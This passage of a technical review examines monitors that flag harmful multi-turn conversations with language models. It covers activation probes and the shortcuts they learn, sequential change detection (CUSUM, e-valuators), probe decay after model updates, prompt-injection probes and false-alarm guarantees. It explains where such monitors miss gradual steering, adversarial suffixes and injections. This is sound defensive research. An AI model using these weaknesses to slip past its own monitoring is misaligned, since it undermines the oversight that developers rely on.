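| Dolly, absent from training | harmless | 79–95% |
| Cleaned prompts | harmless | 8–37% |
| Cleaned prompts, paraphrased | harmless | 83–100% |

The probes flagged most harmless requests that were phrased like the harmful training prompts, but stopped flagging most of them once GPT-4o had reworded them. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

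The near-zero detection on some new datasets probably occurred because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones, from the Alpaca dataset, were mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would classify the harmful instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, and so do worse than guessing.

Some details weaken the case against probes in general. Training on one harmful and one harmless dataset makes such shortcuts unusually easy to learn. The cleaning procedure replaced words with harmless ones that resembled them, which could produce odd sentences. One of its examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing may have helped partly by making such sentences natural again. The paper also reports accuracy at a fixed boundary, which can fall sharply when all the scores in a new dataset shift, even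 if harmful prompts still tend to score above harmless ones.

The loss is much smaller with more varied training data, but it does not disappear. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was above 0.99 for all four models. Leaving the tested dataset out of training lowered the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points, for example from 0.996 to 0.912 for Llama 3.1 8B.

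Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. But Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole loss in performance. Removing 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard methods for improving generalisation did not eliminate the loss.

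The models can recognise harm that the probes miss. *False Sense of Security* asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, and they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. This suggests reading the activations while the model is answering such a question. David and Fomin (2026) tried this in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message. The probe read the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then discarded the added text so that it could not affect the reply.

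The instruction improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and unseen dataset, with average gains per model of up to about 4 AUROC points. The gains were largest where the original probe had done worst. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Their method makes probes transfer better, which answers only the practical part of the criticism.

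The strongest evidence that activations represent harm is still the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which adding the harmfulness direction changed a model's answers about harm. Even if a model has such a direction, a probe can learn an easier feature instead, because any feature that separates the training examples reduces the probe's training loss.

### Harmless conversations also move

A detector that responds to movement works only if harmless conversations stay roughly in place or wander without a pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that conversations with no harmful purpose can move in a consistent way. They had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the replies with text embeddings. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a region shared by all models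 and gradually moved towards one typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors.

Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of the first model's replies, and they treat values above one as a sign of separate regions. But if μ is a model's average final reply and *W* its spread, then for models *A* and *B*

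$$\text{average squared distance} = \lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 + W_A + W_B.$$

Dividing by *W_A* always gives a score of at least 1. Most of the eight reported scores are close to 2, which is what two models with identical replies would score. The plotted paths are better evidence because they moved apart over the turns. The pattern persisted when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates returned to similar regions when repeated.

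Harmless conversations also keep changing, and how they change depends on the model. A change-point test that treats the first few turns as normal could raise an alarm on a harmless conversation just because it has settled into the model's usual style. Ko and Geiping studied text from conversations between models, so the size of this effect in activations, or with human users, is unknown. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that activations also change in some conversations without a harmful request.

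### What a fair test needs

Each possible shortcut calls for harmless conversations that share it with the attacks:

| What the detector may respond to | Harmless conversations to include |
|---|---|
| Length | as many turns as the attacks and messages of similar length, compared turn by turn |
| Topic | a trainee locksmith's questions, alongside an attack that seeks help with a burglary |
| Change of subject | a user who moves abruptly from a recipe to a tax return |
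| Emotional tone | a bereaved user who becomes more distressed and receives sound support |
| Alarming words | a novelist working out a murder plot |
| Data source | conversations written by the same people or models as the attacks |

A detector can look nearly perfect or unusable depending on the harmless conversations used to test it. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that uses gradients, which measure how a model's weights would have to change to make it comply. The detector had an AUROC of 0.98 when separating 537 human-written attacks from 183 synthetic chats, mostly two turns long, about subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUROC was only 0.76 when the harmless conversations were 2,000 real ones from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length. A threshold set on the synthetic chats flagged over 90% of the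 real ones.

Even with length matched, the test was unfair because the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different sources. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with Conf-Guard. One of their datasets combines attacks by human testers with harmless conversations from WildChat, so a score that reflects only the source could still separate them. They wrote that they knew of no dataset that met all their requirements. Hu and colleagues came closer to a fair test by generating harmless conversations that, like attacks, grow more complex, change topic and run long. But their detector's overall false-alarm rate of 2.8% averages these with much easier conversations. A developer would need a separate rate for each kind of conversation, especially emotional ones, where an unnecessary interruption could do harm.

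The most thorough test of matched controls concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes on six open models in the AgentDojo benchmark. The usual test compares moments just after the agent reads an injection with other moments from the same sessions. A classifier given only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had already proposed checking probes against such a baseline and comparing cases at the same step.

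Kale and Vishwanath then built harmless versions of each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the formatting of an injection but contains a harmless notice. They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless training examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold for the standard and new probes.

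| Test case | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, new | Unfamiliar applications, standard | Unfamiliar applications, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probes also used a different classifier. In familiar applications, changing the classifier alone lowered false alarms on twins from 80% to 59%, and the matched examples accounted for the rest of the reduction. Adding harmless moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding twins, so the improvement depended on having harmless examples from the same moments as the attacks.

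The new probes did worse in the last row, missing many more plainly worded attacks in unfamiliar applications. The standard probe's weakness was also much less apparent at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal material in each unfamiliar application, the standard probe caught a median of 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the new one. Training on matched controls therefore reduces false alarms on difficult harmless cases, but doesn't guarantee better detection on ordinary traffic.

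The same method would suit gradual steering. A developer could copy an attack up to the turn before it changes direction, then write a harmless continuation with the same number of turns and a similar tone. The activations are identical until the two versions diverge, so any earlier alarm on the attack would also be a false alarm on the harmless version. Differences after that point would be much better evidence that the detector responds to the steering. A detector that passes this test may still miss people who adapt to it, because tests on fixed attacks overstate how well a detector catches adaptive ones.

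### When the monitored model is updated

A probe's score can also change when the conversations stay the same, because developers regularly update their models and a probe learns its weights from the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Across four monitoring tasks, six layers and five training samples, Duan completed 2,520 tests, all with probes whose AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update.

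Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals fixed.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

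Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests. The rate was 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's reply and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt.

These figures understate the effect on an alarm. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful cases caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. If a developer kept the old threshold instead of resetting it to hold that rate, an update could also change how often the monitor interrupts harmless users.

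In most cases, the information was still there but the probe was reading it along the wrong direction. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan's cheaper repair needs no new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map *A* that converts the new activations *a*′ back into approximately the old ones. The old probe then computes

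$$p = \sigma\big(w\cdot(A\,a') + b\big).$$

Suppose that an update turns every activation in the earlier two-number example by 90 degrees, so that (3, 2) becomes (−2, 3). With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score falls from 3.4 to 1.2, below the midpoint of 2.3, although the conversation has not changed. The map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns (−2, 3) back into (3, 2) and restores the score.

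Duan tried the repair in 216 tests. In 111 of them the probe had deteriorated enough to need it, and the repair succeeded in all 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. Typically, though, harmfulness probes returned to an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates, and privacy probes returned to about their original level. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

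The repair requires a copy of the old model and an updated model with the same architecture, so it may not work for a model trained from scratch. Duan judged success by AUROC on single prompts, but a monitor for gradual steering would also need the map to work on long conversations. Even a perfect repair would only restore what the old probe measured, so if that probe had been responding to length or phrasing, the repaired one would too.

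## Does accumulating evidence catch steering earlier than a threshold?

In the earlier calculations, CUSUM detected drift faster than a fixed threshold with the same average run length. Those calculations assumed that scores were independent and had known distributions, and neither is true of real conversations. A fair experiment would run both methods on the same scores, at the same false alarm rate, and compare how soon each detects harm. Two studies come close to this by testing an accumulating method called the e-valuator against a calibrated threshold, but their results differ on which is faster.

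### The e-valuator against a threshold

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, monitored AI agents that solve problems in several steps. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. The e-valuator uses these scores to raise an alarm when the agent is heading for a wrong answer. It estimates how much more probable the scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

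$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

These densities are unknown, so the researchers train a small classifier for each step to estimate the probability of success from the scores up to that point. Suppose that 60% of all runs succeed and that after three steps the classifier estimates a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen sixfold, from 0.4/0.6 to 0.8/0.2, so *M*₃ is 6.

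If the estimated densities were exact, *M* would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α would cause false alarms in at most a fraction α of successful runs. Because the estimates are imperfect, the main version of the method sets the threshold using the highest *M* from each run in a separate set of successful runs.

In principle, this ratio copes with dependent scores. Each new score multiplies it by

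$$\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{p_{\text{success}}(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})},$$

which is close to 1 if the score only repeats what the earlier ones had already shown. Unlike CUSUM, the method has no reset, because it tests whether a run will fail, not whether a run that began well has changed.

Sadhuka and colleagues compared the e-valuator with a threshold on the verifier's raw score, calibrated the same way. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on the six datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, the e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs at a false-alarm limit of 40%, while the threshold caught 36%. On average, the e-valuator stopped a failing run after 3.2 steps, while the threshold took 4.3. The e-valuator was faster on every other dataset except AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

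Accumulating evidence probably explains only part of the e-valuator's advantage. On HotpotQA, the threshold raised false alarms in 12% of successful runs, compared with 31% for the e-valuator, although the limit was 40%. The advantage would be smaller at equal false-alarm rates. The verifier was a language model that wrote out a probability, and if it kept repeating a few round numbers, there may have been no threshold with a false-alarm rate closer to the limit.

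On MATH, another set of mathematics problems, many of the e-valuator's alarms came immediately after the first step, when there was only one score and so nothing to accumulate. For those alarms, any advantage must come from interpreting scores differently at each step. For example, a score of 0.6 might be alarming after one step and normal after five. A threshold that varied with the step could also use that difference.

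Schirmer and colleagues gave the same scores and calibration data to two versions of the e-valuator and two versions of a single risk-controlled threshold. One e-valuator used the theoretical alarm level of 1/α, the other a calibrated level. One threshold kept false alarms within the limit on average, the other with high probability. The researchers ran three tests:

| Test | Source of the scores | Caught most | Earliest alarms |
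|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B | a verifier trained on mathematics | e-valuator with level 1/α, at strict limits | thresholds |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | a classifier trained on this task, reading token by token | thresholds | thresholds |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | Llama Guard, reading the conversation so far | e-valuator with a calibrated level | thresholds |

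On MATH, the thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than the e-valuators did. The e-valuator with the theoretical level caught the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The calibrated e-valuator caught about as many wrong solutions as the more cautious threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues measured delay as the fraction of the sequence that had passed at the alarm, averaged only over the cases that a monitor correctly flagged. This can make a better monitor look slower. Suppose that monitor A flags five of ten harmful conversations at turn 4 and misses the rest. Monitor B flags the same five at turn 4 and three more at turn 8. If every conversation has ten turns, the averages are:

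| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over flagged conversations | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Average with each miss counted as ten turns | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Monitor B is never later than monitor A, but the first average makes it look slower. The same effect could explain some of the e-valuator's extra delay on the red-teaming conversations, where it caught more cases. It can't explain the FineHarm result, because there the thresholds caught more cases and caught them earlier.

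The red-teaming result is the closest to a test of gradual steering, but it does not measure lead time. Each label covers a whole conversation, so an alarm halfway through could still come after the first harmful reply.

The quality of the scores may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. When Schirmer and colleagues used a mathematics verifier, monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a limit of 30%. Accumulation can add little when single scores are that informative. When they replaced the verifier with a weaker signal, the probability that Mistral gave to its own words, all four monitors did worse and detection fell to around 50%. Accumulation did not make up for the weak signal, although theory predicts that it should help most when signals are weak.

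### Two cases where a running sum helped

CUSUM has done better on streams of tokens. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) used it to find adversarial suffixes, strings that an algorithm appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. The paper's detector, CPD Online, measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at every position in the user's message. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of the next token and higher if many tokens are plausible.

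The detector uses the median entropy of the developer's fixed instructions as a baseline and runs a CUSUM on how far each user token's entropy departs from it. The benchmark has 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts. The researchers chose the harmless prompts so that average perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the whole text is, could not separate the two groups.

They then compared CUSUM with a single-token threshold on Llama 2 7B, using the same two signals. With entropy, CUSUM raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82. With surprise, the negative log-probability of the token that came next, it raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. Averaging surprise over windows of tokens never raised F1 above 0.74. At the threshold that gave the best F1, the entropy version of CUSUM never raised an alarm before the suffix began.

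CUSUM's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack family and tested on that family, CUSUM's mean F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed method.

Prompt length may also have helped CUSUM. The researchers matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but do not report matching them on length. Their main version subtracts nothing from the standardised scores, so the sum has no tendency to fall on harmless text. If the scores were independent with a mean of zero, the sum's expected peak would be about twice as high for a prompt four times as long. Adding 0.5 to every token's score, which makes the sum climb faster with length, improved F1 on all six models tested. This is consistent with an effect of length, but it could also mean that ordinary user text has lower entropy than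 the developer's instructions.

An adversarial suffix is easier for CUSUM to detect than gradual steering because it starts at a definite token, continues for many tokens and disturbs the model's predictions. Someone who steers a conversation gradually can write ordinary sentences throughout. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also point out that the optimality theorems for CUSUM don't apply to their detector, because entropy is not a likelihood ratio and successive tokens are dependent.

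Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, separates the benefit of accumulating evidence from the benefit of a better score. The detectors try to catch the point where a model starts writing something its source documents don't support. Itkin tested them on 2,700 replies in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Each detector reads 33 features per token, such as the probability the model gave the token, and Itkin set every threshold to average one false alarm per 100 supported tokens. The delays below cover only the onsets that each detector caught.

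| Detector | Delay in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, threshold | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted trees, threshold | 17.9 | 40% |
| Boosted trees, CUSUM | 13.4 | – |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| CUSUM with normal distributions | about 41 | – |

The recurrent CUSUM detected steering 19.3 tokens earlier than the linear threshold. The boosted trees' better score accounts for 12.9 of those tokens and accumulation for 4.5. The recurrent network's use of context accounts for the remaining 1.9, which is within the margin of error. The CUSUM that assumed normal distributions was slower than the linear threshold because it accumulated a badly chosen score.

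Itkin estimates that each unsupported token provides 3.5 units of evidence on average, which gives a theoretical minimum delay of (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The recurrent network's score provides only 0.78 units per token, so CUSUM would need 5.9 tokens even if the scores were independent. Rescaling the score cannot shorten this delay, because multiplying every score by a constant multiplies the required threshold by the same constant.

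These detectors are far from usable as alarms. A reply in the test set has about 126 tokens, so a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens produces more than one per harmless reply on average. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, which must explain some of the low detection rates. The fastest detector in the table also caught the smallest share of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the reply, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

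Unsupported passages last about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm tends to come around the time the passage ends. Detecting these passages still suits change-point methods better than detecting steering does, because human annotators could mark the token where each passage began.

### CUSUM on refusal signals across turns

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination most relevant here, a CUSUM that runs across turns on refusal-related projections of activations. Before each reply, the monitor reads an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and projects it onto five directions connected with refusal. A small network combines these five projections with 64 learned features to produce a risk *r* between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network to predict the share of three safety classifiers that would label the reply harmful.

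The monitor converts the risk to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds κ of harmless conversations and accumulates the result:

$$G_t = \max\!\Big(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\Big).$$

Suppose κ is −3 and three turns have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their log-odds are −2.2, −1.4 and −0.8. CUSUM subtracts κ from each and adds the results, so the sum rises to 0.8, 2.4 and then 4.6. A CUSUM threshold of 4 would trigger an alarm on the third turn, but a threshold of 0.5 on the risk of each turn would not trigger one.

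If the sum is high but still below the alarm level, another network forecasts the next three turns. It simulates eight futures in which the user sends messages typical of attacks and eight in which the user sends harmless ones. If the attack messages raise the sum much more than the harmless ones do, the monitor sounds the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three benchmarks of multi-turn attacks. They compared it with five text classifiers that judge each turn separately and three methods that retrain the model to resist attacks. Lead time is measured from the first reply that at least two of the three safety classifiers labelled harmful. The table gives the range of results across methods and benchmarks.

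| Method | AUROC | False positive rate | Mean lead time, turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 0.65–0.82 | 11.5–23.8% | −0.89 to −0.07 |
| Retrained models | 0.82–0.90 | 4.2–9.4% | 0.23–0.55 |
| SafeDream | 0.91–0.92 | 6.6–8.0% | 1.06–1.20 |

The monitor runs before the model replies, so a lead time of about one turn is more than enough to stop the first harmful reply. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, a control that many probe studies lack.

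This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CUSUM, since SafeDream also differs from the other methods in its signal, training and forecasts. Yan and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that early alarms came mainly from forecasting the next turns, while CUSUM mainly suppressed false ones. Suppressing false alarms can still allow earlier detection, because a developer can then lower the threshold until the false alarm rate returns to its previous level.

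SafeDream may also do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers cross-validated within each benchmark, so the monitor had trained on conversations similar to the ones it was tested on. One benchmark was SafeDialBench, where Kulkarni's probes failed without training on it. Long conversations could also be a problem. SafeDream subtracts the harmless average, so its total, like CPD Online's sum, doesn't tend to fall during a harmless conversation.

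### When the score already contains the history

CUSUM is designed for scores that each bring new evidence. A probe that reads the whole conversation may produce something quite different. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the evidence of drift that the first three turns supply, measured as log-likelihood ratios. An ideal probe that reads everything so far would output, apart from a constant,

$$s_1 = \ell_1, \qquad s_2 = \ell_1+\ell_2, \qquad s_3 = \ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3.$$

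This score has already accumulated the evidence, as supporters of a fixed threshold argue. Adding up the scores gives

$$s_1+s_2+s_3 = 3\ell_1 + 2\ell_2 + \ell_3,$$

which counts the opening turn three times and the latest turn once. For gradual steering, where the evidence tends to come late, these are the wrong weights.

Real probes are noisy, and averaging several scores could still reduce the noise. How much it helps depends on how strongly the noise in different turns is correlated. If every pair of turns has correlation ρ, averaging *n* scores multiplies the separation between harmful and harmless conversations by

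$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

Averaging ten independent scores from a probe with a single-turn AUROC of 0.76 would raise the AUROC to 0.99. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would raise it only to 0.78.

Published results show strong dependence in related signals, though not in activation probes across turns. The recurrent score in Itkin's study had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for replies that could put users at psychological risk, such as those in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions. In 705 conversations, a reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to have a given risk factor if the previous reply had it.

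Suppose a detector flags 5% of replies overall, but 25% of those that follow a flagged reply. Three flags in a row would then occur about once in 320 sets of three consecutive replies, compared with once in 8,000 if flags were independent. Such runs may be real drift, which CUSUM ought to catch, or the detector repeating one mistake on similar replies. With a threshold calculated for independent scores, both would count as overwhelming evidence of drift.

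The experiments partly support this account. In Itkin's study, CUSUM saved 4.5 tokens when added to boosted trees, which score each token separately, but only 1.9 when added to the recurrent network, which has a memory. Alshaalan and Rodrigues got their largest gain from surprise, which measures how unexpected a token is given everything before it, so it scores almost only what is new. The e-valuators were slower than a threshold in the red-teaming test, where Llama Guard read the whole conversation so far.

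The e-valuator's original results fit less well. Those verifiers also scored everything so far, yet the accumulating method performed clearly better. A weak verifier's scores are far from ideal, so a second model can learn to correct its mistakes, including the way its scores shift from step to step. Accumulation is therefore pointless only if the score depends on the whole history and uses it well.

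A probe's final score may fail to accumulate evidence from earlier turns in the conversations it is meant to catch. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no message contains explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless requests. If so, the final score has lost the earlier evidence. A running sum of the scores could help if earlier scores had been higher, but not if the probe scored every turn as harmless.

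### How much a short conversation leaves to gain

Even with independent scores, how much accumulating evidence can help depends on the probe. The table assumes a ten-turn conversation in which drift begins on turn 5, false alarms in 5% of harmless conversations, and normally distributed scores, as in the earlier examples. Its upper limit applies to any monitor, even one that knows when drift would begin.

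| Separation between drifting and harmless turns | Caught by turn 10, fixed threshold | Upper limit for any monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 79% |
| 2 | 87% | 99.9% |

CUSUM would fall below the upper limit because it has to allow for steering that starts at any turn. It could still improve a lot on a threshold with the weaker probe, but much less with the stronger one, where the main benefit would be an alarm a few turns sooner. So short conversations don't by themselves rule out a gain from accumulating evidence. A bigger concern is that ten turns may provide far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

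Scoring each token would supply more observations. If scores were as correlated as in Itkin's study, where about 22 successive tokens carried as much information as one independent token, a 500-token reply would provide the equivalent of about 23 independent scores. This could help catch harm soon after it begins within a reply. It helps less with steering across turns, because hundreds of scores from one acceptable reply mostly carry information about that reply. A running sum across replies would also give long replies more weight than short ones, wherever they occurred in the conversation.

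Another option is to score only what each turn adds. Zhang and colleagues allow classifiers that read either the latest turn alone or the whole conversation, and leave the choice to experiment. Reading the latest message alone loses too much, since Husieva and Alvarez found that removing the earlier conversation generally lowered the AUROC. A monitor could instead read everything and subtract the previous score. If *s*₀ is the score before the conversation starts, CUSUM on these differences simplifies to

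$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}+s_t-s_{t-1}) = s_t - \min(s_0,\dots,s_t).$$

A sequential test can track how far the probe's score has risen above its lowest point so far. For log-odds scores of −4, −5, −4.5, −3 and −1.5, the rise is 0, 0, 0.5, 2 and 3.5. An alarm level of 3 would catch this conversation on the last turn, while a fixed score threshold of zero would miss it. A nurse whose scores stay near −1 throughout would not trigger an alarm if the starting baseline *s*₀ were set to the nurse's first score.

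The rule comes from algebra, not from an experiment. Like NeuroFilter's displacement, it depends on only two points in the conversation, so a single unusually low score can create a false rise. A developer could compare it with a fixed threshold and an ordinary CUSUM on the same activation scores, setting all three to the same false-alarm rate per conversation and including every missed attack when measuring delay.

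## What can a false-alarm guarantee promise?

Before comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate, a developer has to decide how to define that rate. The developer can promise that few harmless turns will trigger an alarm, that few harmless conversations will, or that false alarms in a long stream will be far apart on average. The developer can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms across all users that are false. A monitor that looks strict by one of these measures can be useless by another.

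### Converting one promise into another

In the earlier calculations, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 had an average run length of 938 turns. This average alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate per conversation, because a monitor that raised an alarm on the first turn of half of all harmless conversations, and on turn 1,875 of the rest, would also average 938 turns.

The conversion depends on how false alarms are spread over time. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for a class of statistics that includes Shiryaev-Roberts, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. The statistic keeps falling back to low values, and each new climb has about the same small chance of reaching the threshold. CUSUM behaves in much the same way, so for an average run length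 γ,

$$P(\text{false alarm within } m \text{ turns}) \approx 1 - e^{-m/\gamma}.$$

For conversations of 20 turns, this gives a false-alarm rate of 1 − *e*^(−20/938), or about 2.1%. The true rate is somewhat lower because each conversation starts with the sum at zero, and the sum usually needs several turns to reach 5.

At 2.1%, a million harmless conversations produce about 21,000 false alarms. Suppose that there are also 100 harmful conversations and that the monitor catches 80 of them. The share of alarms that are correct is then

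$$\frac{80}{80 + 21{,}100} \approx 0.4\%.$$

| Measure | Value for this monitor |
|---|---|
| False alarms per harmless turn | 0.11% |
| Harmless conversations with an alarm | 2.1% |
| Average run length | 938 turns |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99.6% |

The first three values describe only harmless conversations, so a developer can estimate them from harmless data. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common harm is. With 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 100 and the same detection rate, 3.7% of alarms would be correct.

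A higher threshold can improve this share, but it slows detection. If the monitor still caught 80 attacks, it could raise only 80 false alarms in a million conversations for half its alarms to be correct. That requires an average run length of about 250,000 turns. Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of 21.5 turns at that setting, up from 10.3 and longer than the conversation. If the probe separated harmless and drifting turns by two standard deviations instead of one, the average delay would rise from 3.3 turns to 6.1.

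Supporters of first alarms that take little compute reply that it is acceptable for most of them to be false if each one only triggers a second check. In this example, the second check would examine about 2% of conversations. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the true ones, 211 false and 72 true alarms would remain, so a quarter would be correct. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. The second check also has to be fast, since human reviewers who spent five minutes on each first alarm would need nearly 1,800 hours.

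### Short conversations and long histories

A false-alarm rate per conversation suits short chats because it limits how many harmless ones the monitor interrupts. It is much less informative about a person who uses the model every day. At 10 turns a day and an average run length of 938 turns, a harmless user would get a false alarm about every three months and would have a 98% chance of at least one within a year.

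The developer could instead limit the chance that a harmless user ever gets a false alarm. This requires the bettor to divide a single unit of money among all possible starting turns. The Shiryaev-Roberts bettor described earlier stakes a new unit at every turn, which makes a false alarm certain in the long run.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, give the bet that starts at turn *j* a share of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). These shares add up to one over an unlimited stream. To reach a given threshold by itself, a bet that starts at turn ν must therefore grow by an extra factor of ν(ν + 1), which adds

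$$\log\big(\nu(\nu+1)\big)$$

to the evidence required. If drift starts on turn 5, the extra evidence is 3.4 units. The probe with a separation of two standard deviations supplies two units per drifting turn, so this takes about 1.7 turns. If drift starts on turn 1,000 of a user's history, the extra evidence is 13.8 units and takes about seven turns. With the weaker probe, which supplies half a unit per turn, it takes about 28.

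Saha and Ramdas show that when a user's normal score level isn't known in advance, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes the average detection delay infinite. The level after a real change could be the normal level of some other harmless user, for whom the detector must usually raise no alarm at all, so there must also be some chance that it never raises an alarm after the real change.

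The strict promise requires much less extra evidence when conversations have a maximum length. If no conversation exceeds 20 turns, the bettor can put 1/20 of the money on each possible starting turn. The extra evidence needed is then log 20, or 3.0 units, no matter when the drift starts. The added delay is reasonable for a strong probe, which needs only 1.5 more turns, but not for the weaker one, which needs six.

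When the history is long, limiting false alarms within any recent period is more practical. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, developed a method for doing this with smartphone data from young people with unstable moods, where too many alerts could lead clinicians to ignore them. The method limits the probability of at least one false alarm in any given window, such as seven days. They simulate many streams without a change, record the most extreme test result in each window, and set the threshold so that this result crosses it in only the permitted share of windows.

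The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the days, was too cautious in the simulations. Tests on successive days use overlapping data, so their errors tend to occur together. The simulated method detected substantially more real changes while keeping false alarms close to the target. However, the underlying data in the simulations were independent from day to day, which may not be true of a user's conversations.

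Under the exponential formula, a user with 10 turns a day has a 27% chance of a false alarm in any 30 days if the average run length is 938 turns. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an average run length of nearly 30,000 turns.

A monitor that restarts with every conversation is also slower to detect a change that comes at the start. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated four detectors with an average run length of 1,000. All four were slowest when the change came at the first observation, because their statistics started far from the threshold. Carrying the statistic over between conversations would reduce this delay for some users and could help catch a request that someone spreads over several chats. The developer would then need a false-alarm guarantee that covers the user's whole history.

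### Scores that depend on earlier scores

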